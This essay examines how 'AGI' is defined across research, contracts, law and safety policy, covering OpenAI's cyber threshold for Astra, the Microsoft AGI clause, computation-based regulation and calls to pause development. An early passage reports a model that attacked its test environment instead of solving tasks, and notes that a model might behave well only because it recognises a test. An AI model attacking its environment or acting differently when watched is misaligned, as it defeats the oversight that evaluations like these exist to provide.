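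It is easier to check whether a model meets a threshold than whether it is AGI, but checking still requires judgement. The published evidence for Astra comes from tests on a few pieces of software, and readers have to decide whether these amount to "many" critical systems. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards. It gave itself the more burdensome rating, which counts in its favour, but a company under commercial pressure could interpret the same wording differently.

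The Critical rating does not forbid a release either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra its most capable broadly deployed model. The safety of that release depends on how well the safeguards work. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. This calculation shows why refusals alone are not enough, although attempts are not really independent and OpenAI has other safeguards that could catch an attacker whom the model fails to refuse.

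The company also set very hard security tasks and watched whether models attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognised the test would also behave this way.

### The Safety Report's choice of term

The International AI Safety Report avoids making AGI its subject for similar reasons. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, and his colleagues explained in the January 2025 edition that AGI has no universally accepted definition and usually refers to a possible future system. Several existing models, by contrast, already counted as general-purpose AI. A review also has much more evidence to draw on when it covers systems that researchers can test.

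The wider term also lets experts work together without agreeing on whether AGI is close or even possible. They can assess fraud, biological weapons and loss of control in the same report without having to say that a model has reached human level. The term "general-purpose" sets the scope of study, but it covers both a chatbot that can barely write a letter and a system that could run a company, so readers still need information about particular abilities to judge how dangerous a model is.

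### Abilities in combination

Testing abilities separately can miss dangers that arise when they are combined. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to involve such combinations. They also observed that large-scale harm is hard to cause, and that even determined, well-resourced terrorists often fail. Someone who can design a weapon may not be able to buy the materials, recruit help or avoid the police, but a broadly competent AI system could help at every stage.

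Suppose an attack has four stages, all of which must succeed. If the stages are independent, a model that succeeds at each stage half the time completes the attack in 6% of attempts. If its success rate at each stage rises to 80%, it completes the attack in 41% of attempts. A company with a 90% threshold for each ability would have nothing to report, although the attack had become more than six times as likely to work.

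This is a good reason to write thresholds for whole tasks. OpenAI's second condition does this by covering an attack from start to finish, including planning and autonomy. Sarma and colleagues add that safety measures should depend on whether a new ability changes the balance between, for example, attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. Skill at finding flaws is less dangerous if defenders get it first and can repair their systems quickly.

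Whole-task thresholds still cover only dangers that someone has thought of. They also don't cover structural risks, which Shevlane et al. and Shah et al. both leave out. If companies and governments gradually handed most of their decisions to AI because it was cheaper, people could lose much of their influence without any model attacking anything. For this risk, the breadth of AI's competence matters more than any single dangerous skill, so a measure of how much human work machines can do would give a better warning than a cybersecurity test.

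### Present harms and narrow systems

In a March 2023 statement, AGI critics Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that talk of powerful future minds draws attention away from harm that companies are already causing. They cited the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Such harm often involves ordinary software. In the Netherlands, a program that scored applicants for childcare benefits contributed to a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

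The claim about attention is partly testable. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. People who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that the claim is wrong about public opinion. We can infer little from it about legislators or research funders, who have limited time and money and may have to choose between the two kinds of risk.

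Talk of AGI can also draw attention away from narrow systems that are dangerous on a large scale. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes a program that designed possible medicines and normally avoided toxic ones. As an experiment, Fabio Urbina and colleagues made it favour toxicity. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new ones that it predicted would be more toxic. The researchers made none of the molecules, and making them would have required laboratory skills, ingredients and a way to escape detection, but a person or another program could supply those. The program would not meet any definition of AGI, and a rule written for general-purpose AI would not cover it.

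## What happens when a contract or a law depends on AGI?

A contract or law that depends on an event needs a way to establish that the event has happened. From July 2019 until April 2026, part of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft depended on AGI, and the two companies changed the terms several times before they dropped that condition. Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by defining AI models by the amount of computation used to train them.

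### "Pre-AGI" technology

When Microsoft made its first investment of $1 billion, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal would not cover AGI. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology, and that the licences would help pay for its work on AGI. According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, the exclusion was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of the new capabilities.

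The announcement described AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. The contract, which set a different standard, stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a business. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter's definition with "system" in place of "systems". Taken literally, the contract required one system that could do most valuable work, whereas a collection of specialised systems might satisfy the Charter.

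According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had also stated publicly by 2023 that the six members of its non-profit board would determine when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and commercial terms would not cover the resulting system. That wording no longer appears in OpenAI's *Our structure*, which describes the company's October 2025 reorganisation.

### The $100 billion test

Most of the story between 2019 and 2025 comes from press reports. In December 2024 The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement contained a financial test. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft (quoted in Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). According to documents OpenAI gave to investors, that total was about $100 billion. OpenAI was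 losing money at the time and, according to The Decoder, did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

This test looks nothing like the definition in the 2019 contract, but a later report suggests that the companies used two tests. The Algorithmage's *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (2025), a copy of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes them as follows:

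- OpenAI's board could declare AGI on its own, provided that it acted in good faith. OpenAI could then limit Microsoft's access to its future technology.
- OpenAI could declare "sufficient AGI" once its systems were able to earn the profits it owed Microsoft. Microsoft had to agree, and OpenAI could then sell or license all its technology to other cloud providers.

The $100 billion test was probably for "sufficient AGI", although The Information presented it as the test for AGI itself. The reports also differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. One of The Information's sources said Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI, which would have made an ordinary declaration of AGI much less threatening.

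Some Microsoft executives objected to the clause in 2019 because they thought it arbitrary and unenforceable. According to the *Journal*, their chief executive, Satya Nadella, accepted it because Microsoft was so far behind in AI. By June 2025 Microsoft wanted either to remove the clause or to keep exclusive access to OpenAI's technology after AGI.

### From an expert panel to fixed dates

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI published the main terms of a new agreement. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies did not name the panel's members, disclose its criteria or define AGI.

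Six months later they replaced these terms. The main differences, as far as the companies published them, concern four of Microsoft's rights.

| Microsoft's right | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | until 2032, including models made after AGI | until 2032 |
| Exclusive licence | until AGI | none |
| Access to confidential research methods | until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first | not in the published summary |
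| Share of OpenAI's revenue | until the panel verified AGI | until 2030, with a cap on the total |

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft saying that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). The statement did not include the definition.

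The amendment of 27 April made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The published summary doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase that the clause was no longer in effect, but added "as far as I can tell". *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, a *Financial Times* report carried by the *Irish Times*, states outright that the companies scrapped it. The report quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

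That report's description of the clause as a threat to cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology fits the earlier contract better than the October terms, which had already given Microsoft access to the models through 2032, even after AGI. By April the clause mainly put at risk Microsoft's exclusivity and its share of the revenue, reportedly 20%. Microsoft gave up the exclusivity and secured the revenue share until 2030.

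The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the companies reopened negotiations because OpenAI wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud service and Microsoft feared this would violate their contract. The change was not forced by an approaching breakthrough.

### Why the clause was a bad trigger

OpenAI never formally declared AGI, so no court or panel had to test the clause. The clause still had several faults, starting with who would make the declaration.

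OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, and Microsoft from denying it. Suppose OpenAI took in $30 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20% of it. A successful declaration four years before the payments were due to end would save OpenAI $24 billion. If a lawsuit over the declaration cost $1 billion, even a 5% chance of winning would be worth more than that, at $1.2 billion. This calculation leaves out the harm to the partnership, which OpenAI relied on for computing power. That harm was probably the strongest reason not to try. But the threat of a declaration could still be useful to OpenAI in negotiations. Fortune (2025) reports that people saw the declaration as possible leverage for OpenAI, and that Microsoft worried about a premature one.

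The expert panel would have reduced this problem, since OpenAI could no longer decide alone. But OpenAI could still choose when to ask the panel, and the panel would have needed a definition it could apply.

The Charter's definition is very hard to apply, partly because it leaves open whether "most" work means most occupations, workers or wages. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* adds that it may be impossible to measure a system's performance at work before anyone deploys it. The *Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI based on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is only one occupation, well short of most valuable work, but the definition is so loose that Microsoft might have struggled to prove such a declaration was in bad faith.

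Courts can enforce a vague contract term such as "reasonable efforts", which companies routinely promise, because they have decided many earlier disputes about it and can ask what other firms do. They have no such precedents for AGI, and there is hardly any expert agreement they could use instead. In February 2025, Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Later that year, Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set the goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that they would "define what that means" when the time came, rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

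The $100 billion test is easier to check, but it measures profit rather than intelligence. Apple earns roughly that much every year, mostly by selling phones and related services, so profits of that size don't require AGI. Conversely, a company could build an AGI and earn little from it if competitors had equally good systems and prices fell, or if it gave the system away. Someone would also have had to estimate future revenue and costs, because OpenAI's systems only had to be *able* to generate the profits.

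The financial test makes sense as protection for Microsoft, which would not lose its most valuable rights until OpenAI could pay what it owed. But that protection doesn't require the idea of AGI. The April 2026 agreement limits the payments directly, with a cap and an end date that either company can check.

When Brockman told reporters in September that he thought GPT-6 Astra qualified as AGI, his opinion had no bearing on what OpenAI owed under the April terms. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to consider whether he was preparing a claim worth billions.

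AGI still has a place in OpenAI's legal structure. Its business is a public benefit corporation, which must advance its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In Delaware, where the company is incorporated, directors must balance that mission against shareholders' financial interests, and generally only shareholders with a significant stake can sue them for failing to do so. The vagueness of the term "AGI" matters less here because the directors' duty does not begin or end when someone builds AGI.

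### The promise to stop competing

The Charter also commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of development could become a race without time for safety precautions. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

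Someone has to estimate the percentage, so the promise is less precise than it looks. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the combined forecast put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 2042, so by that estimate no company would be close. An executive who expects AI to build its own successor by 2028 could easily conclude that several companies already are. OpenAI would also have to judge whether a competitor shared the right values and took safety seriously enough. The promise also applies only if the competitor is ahead, and companies that release rival models within weeks of each other can each believe they are in the lead.

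OpenAI could save money under the Microsoft contract by declaring that it had reached AGI, but the Charter gives it a reason not to admit that a competitor is about to reach AGI, because it would then have to give up its own project. No outsider has the right to decide for OpenAI whether a competitor is that close. A formal agreement to stop competing could also violate competition law, depending on its terms.

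OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the promise. It perhaps came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when its board approached Anthropic about a merger shortly after dismissing Altman, according to The Information. Anthropic declined, and the board did not publicly present the approach as a response to Anthropic's being close to AGI.

The promise was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but it does not appear in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which Altman published the day before the Microsoft amendment. He expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is an expectation, not a commitment like the Charter's, and OpenAI would work with its competitors instead of standing aside for them. In June, OpenAI (2026) repeated its AGI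 mission and said that the five principles in Altman's statement guide its work.

The newer text is a weaker promise, but its condition is more useful because OpenAI and its competitors could agree that they have a serious safety problem without agreeing on how close anyone is to AGI. They would still need to decide what counts as a serious problem and when they have solved it.

### Laws based on computation

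The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models and does not use AGI as a legal category. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 added a rough test, which a model meets if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, images or video. A large model that can only transcribe speech would still be too narrow to qualify.

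Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and exceeds the threshold.

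A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

A threshold based on training computation avoids the main problems of the Microsoft clause. A developer can estimate the computation before training begins, and an inspector can compare the figure with records of which chips ran and for how long. Developers have a reason to underreport, but they can't dispute the meaning of "operation" the way they can dispute "most economically valuable work".

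However, computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The original GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, which puts it above the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model from December 2024, is well below the threshold. It uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the same rule of thumb. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a developer could match a model that now needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations with about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years.

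The Act partly allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark performance or number of users, and it can change the threshold. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risks. Regulators therefore use the threshold to decide which models to examine first, and they can correct it with better evidence.

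California and New York set AI developers' duties by both training computation and company size. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish certain information about it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar thresholds.

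Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford a compliance department, but it measures danger no better than the $100 billion test does. A well-funded start-up with no customers could train a model as capable as Google's and have fewer duties under California law. The legislature may have accepted this to protect small companies, and because few of them could pay for 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, so the thresholds may be updated.

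### AGI and superintelligence in federal texts

Some official texts in the United States name AGI or superintelligence. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. It described AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would also outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition combines two very different levels of ability, which would invite a lawsuit if it appeared in a law. The recommendation was not binding, so the contradiction had no legal consequences.

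The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study, among other things, technologies that could lead to AGI, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The department's duty starts on a fixed date whether or not AGI is near, and the provision imposes no new obligations on AI companies.

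A bill that the senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go much further. It defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics:

- it can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives
- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks
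- it may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control

Most researchers would call a system an AGI even if it only *matches* people across most tasks. The bill also counts a system that someone could easily modify to have these characteristics, which makes the category wider still and harder to check.

But if Congress passed the bill, a court could enforce its main requirement without deciding what superintelligence is. Developers would have to submit any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day if they deployed one without complying. The definition of superintelligence matters for the department's planning, because the department would have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation.

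President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that month that the companies had promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but a company that falsely claimed in public to follow it could face a complaint under existing law for deceiving consumers. Such a case would depend on whether the company had appointed its auditor or set up its committee, which is much easier to establish than whether it had built a superintelligence.

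## Where do the three uses conflict?

An AI system might do 95% of remote office tasks as well as the median professional and find flaws in software as well as an expert, yet have no body and keep nothing it learns between sessions. Whether that system is an AGI depends on the definition.

| Standard | Does the system meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | Arguably | It can do most desk work, but "outperform humans" may require more than matching the median |
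| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Probably | It reaches the median on most mental tasks, unless learning is compulsory |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | No | It cannot do every task, and cannot do physical ones at all |
| Profile of ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | It scores zero for storing new memories, so its total cannot exceed 90% |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | No | It cannot assemble the Ferrari |
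| Transformative AI | Unknown | The effect depends on its price and on who adopts it |
| A cyber threshold set at expert skill in finding flaws | Yes | It already has that skill |

A developer who wants AGI would probably work on the system's memory next. A forecaster who had predicted high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for that year would have been wrong. A security official would want safeguards before anyone released the system.

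If the developer succeeds and the system can remember, that improvement brings the research goal closer but also increases the risk. The system can do an employee's job better, but it can also run a cyberattack over several months because it remembers which defences it has already tried.

### Building what one fears

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Ten months later he co-founded OpenAI. He, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei continued to build more capable systems after signing a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

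In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that the benefits of AGI are so great that stopping its development forever is neither possible nor desirable. Anthropic describes its position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers in the lead than to leave that position to others. It also says that some safety research requires access to the most advanced models.

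A careful company can reduce the risk of catastrophe by joining the race to build AGI, but not if its entry makes a competitor much less careful. Suppose a careless company is certain to build AGI and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe with it. A careful company, whose own risk would be 10%, enters the field and has an even chance of getting there first. The overall risk falls to 15%. But competition may lead the careless company to skip some of its safety tests. If its risk rises above 30%, the overall risk will be higher than the 20% it was before the careful company entered.

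Any developer can also believe it is the careful one. The argument about research is better, but it justifies having access to advanced models, which outside researchers could also have, rather than racing to build them.

### Calls to prohibit or slow development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did so. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* describes its next major statement, from October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when a broad consensus of scientists expects the work to be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was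 not another request for a temporary pause.

Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Steve Bannon, and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

The ban would cover AI vastly more capable than humans, so the office system would remain legal. This probably made the statement easier to sign for people who want AI to do paperwork or help find medicines. But a government would have to stop a dangerous project before anyone had finished and tested the system, so it would need an indirect measure, such as the amount of computation used in training. If an intelligence explosion is possible, a ban that allows AGI but not superintelligence might leave very little time between the two.

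The statement also doesn't specify what share of scientists makes a consensus. This matters less for now, because answers about extinction in AI Impacts' surveys suggest that researchers are far from agreeing that superintelligence would be safe.

In 2026 the debate turned to the speed of development. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other companies did. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

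A company can invite evaluators in without losing much ground to its competitors, but if it slows down alone, it may fall behind. An agreement among companies to slow down would avoid this, but it could violate competition law and would also protect the leaders from smaller rivals.

Others rejected the idea of a general slowdown. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied it was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. His position reflects a common argument that a country which slows down will hand the lead to China. That is a serious objection to slowing down alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that includes China, provided each side can check what the other is doing, for instance by inspecting data centres.

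Sarma and colleagues describe other harms of excessive precaution. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a start-up. Restrictions can hold back AI tools that defend computer networks, and they can prevent discoveries, a loss that nobody can count. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause on training larger models, the first models after the pause could be a much bigger jump than people are used to.

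These losses depend on what is banned. A hospital could still use the office system under a ban on superintelligence, but that system might never exist if the ban covered training anything better than today's models.

### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Predictions of AGI attract money and talent, which bring AGI closer if those are what its development needs. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 funding round, in which investors led by SoftBank put up to $40 billion into the company explicitly to pay for AGI research.

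Suppose AGI requires $1 trillion of spending on research and computers, which would take ten years at $100 billion a year. If a forecaster predicts AGI in five years and investors respond by doubling their spending, AGI will arrive in five years as predicted, although it would have taken ten without the forecast. But if AGI also requires an idea that nobody will have for ten years, the extra spending would not bring AGI sooner and the forecast would be wrong.

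The best-known forecast of this kind is Moore's law, usually stated as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Gordon Moore, who made the original prediction in 1965 and later co-founded Intel, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as Sarma and colleagues report. Companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it, and the American semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for its plans. This worked well because anyone could count transistors. A forecast of AGI can't coordinate an industry in the same way, since companies would disagree about whether they were on schedule. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete would be a better target, at least where researchers can still measure it.

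The influence of forecasts also makes them harder to check. Sarma and colleagues rate investment as one of the more robust signals of where AI is heading, because it shows that people in the industry expect progress soon. They say these ratings account for how independent each signal is, but in the same chapter they explain that optimistic forecasts drive funding. If people invest because they have read the forecasts, their investment is poor evidence that the forecasts are right.

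Many forecasters also have a financial interest in what people believe about AGI. A chief executive who says AGI is two years away may be raising money at the time. Someone with shares in AI companies can make AGI look closer by betting in a prediction market, most easily when few others are betting. Financial interests can also affect the tests that forecasters rely on. OpenAI paid for the development of the mathematics test FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

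A forecast that serves a financial interest can still be right, and not every forecast that AGI will arrive soon serves one. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. (OpenAI later let him keep them.) He went on to predict AGI within a few years.

Warnings can prevent what they predict. If governments take precautions because of a forecast and the disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster looks foolish, and it is very hard to tell whether the warning worked or was a false alarm.

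### When a date mistimes preparation

A government might use the 2023 AI Impacts survey to plan for HLMI in 2047. If it needed ten years to prepare, it would start in 2037, eleven years after OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity. The forecast could still be right, because it did not cover cyberattacks.

An early forecast can also cause problems. Officials who expect AGI next year may choose emergency measures over slow work such as training inspectors. If AGI does not arrive by then, people may take the next warning less seriously.

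Even for AGI itself, the median forecast is a poor guide to when to start preparing. The aggregate forecast in the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Suppose preparing for an early arrival costs $2 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if HLMI did arrive early. At a 10% chance, the expected saving is $10 billion, so preparation is worthwhile even though HLMI will probably come much later.

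Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use this sort of reasoning to justify almost any precaution. If the imagined damage is $100 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of it would justify spending $100 million, and nobody can estimate a chance that small. They therefore recommend starting with measures that are useful on any timeline, such as building up the government's ability to test AI systems.

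The definition of AGI also affects planning. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

A better definition may not resolve all these conflicts. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that people disagree about AGI because their values conflict, so the lack of an agreed definition is not temporary. For example, the office system looks much more general to someone who thinks mainly of law and accounting than to someone who thinks of nursing and childcare, and they can't use test results to settle which kind of work matters more.

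In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie described concepts, such as art and democracy, that people dispute endlessly without being confused. He illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. One team relies on the speed of its bowling, another on direction, and others on height or spin. There are no points or judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. Each team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs does, and they have good arguments for it, but none that could settle the matter.

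Gallie listed conditions that such a concept must meet. AGI meets some of them much better than others.

| Gallie's condition | Does AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| It refers to a valued achievement | Yes as a research goal, but as a risk concept it refers to a danger |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, including breadth, level, learning and autonomy |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes: ARC Prize puts learning first, and OpenAI puts paid work first |
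| What counts as the achievement can change in ways that nobody can predict | Yes, as people keep changing the tests in response to new models |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and has some grasp of their criteria | Sometimes, though many people assume that everyone means the same thing |

Gallie then considered the objection that the teams might not be competing. One wants to bowl fast and another wants to bowl straight, and they only think they are playing the same game. He replied that their contest is real if they all developed their styles by imitating the same exemplar, a team or tradition that everyone accepts as showing how to play. Without an exemplar, people may be using one word for different things.

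The obvious exemplar for AGI is the human mind. It fits the dispute between Gary Marcus and the philosophers and scientists who declared in *Nature* that AGI had arrived, because both sides start from what people can do and disagree about which gaps matter. It works less well for a definition based on economic growth, which a collection of machines could satisfy without resembling a mind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint from June 2026, also finds that "intelligence" has several of Gallie's properties, but leaves open whether the parties share an exemplar.

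AGI therefore seems to be a contested concept among researchers who want to build or recognise a general mind. Using different words would not settle much of their disagreement about what makes a mind general. The conflicts between the three uses, however, are mostly verbal. An economist who predicts growth and an official who worries about cyberattacks are not trying to describe the same achievement, so they could end much of their disagreement by using different words.

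### Agreeing on definitions first

The author of that preprint, J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes that people should settle which definition applies before they judge a claim that AGI has arrived. The proposal doesn't add another definition. It provides a way to assess existing ones on five questions:

- Could competent people agree on the result of a test?
- Does the definition require breadth across different fields, fixed in advance?
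- Does it say whether the system must act autonomously?
- Does it specify precisely what to compare the system with?
- Does the same rule keep the same meaning over time?

Each answer is high, partial or low, and Aguilera Briones deliberately gives no total.

| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
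| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Profile of ten abilities | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial |

A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who decides whether a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision, and who may change the rule. It would have exposed the main weakness of Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, which initially let OpenAI declare that it had achieved AGI even though it stood to gain from doing so.

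The audit is also meant for countries that have to use other people's definitions. The nineteen countries in a Latin American AI index produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its AI investment. They have little influence over the tests and thresholds large developers and their governments choose. Aguilera Briones wants such countries to be able to challenge a definition before they write it into their own rules, and acknowledges that the author's own research programme would benefit if they took up the idea.

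The framework is useful for finding gaps in a definition, but it often doesn't show which of two good definitions is better. The profile of ten abilities and Chollet's definition get identical marks, although one measures what a system can do and the other measures how efficiently it learns. The marks are also one person's judgement, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has checked whether others would give the same marks.

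The most useful part may be the admission that the right definition depends on its purpose. The five questions are designed to reach a public verdict on whether a system qualifies. A definition for coordination can be vaguer, one for forecasting should follow measurable trends, and one that triggers safety precautions should allow some false alarms, which would be unacceptable in a contract. These differences are a strong reason to stop looking for a single definition that serves every use. They also limit the advice to agree on definitions first, which makes sense for a contract but not for a dangerous ability that already exists. Aguilera Briones accepts that research on risks can go ahead without the AGI label.

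### Acting on what one can observe

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should base their decisions on things they can observe, and that different decisions need different evidence. Security measures should depend on a system's demonstrated capabilities, even before its release. Help for workers can wait until employment, wages or productivity change, but governments need years to prepare the programmes. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

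Under this approach, officials would not need to decide whether the office system is an AGI. They would respond immediately to its skill at finding software flaws and watch employment figures for its effect on office work. If it later completed several-week software projects on its own, they would reconsider any plan that assumes AGI is far away.

Sarma and colleagues call for explicit, concrete triggers but warn against treating them as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other tests, which once would have seemed remarkable, but no single result led to a dramatic change in policy. It is hard to know in advance which results will matter, and the right response depends on circumstances.

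The caution is reasonable, but a trigger that only requires officials to think again is easy to ignore. For the most dangerous abilities, a firmer commitment seems better, such as a ban on releasing the system until specified safeguards are in place. The Astra designation shows that a company can act on such a threshold without settling whether its model is an AGI. For slower changes, such as those in employment, a commitment to review the evidence is probably enough.

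Officials who rely on observable triggers also need some forecast of what is coming, because by the time they observe a dangerous ability, it may be too late to train the experts who could deal with it.

### The case for one loose word

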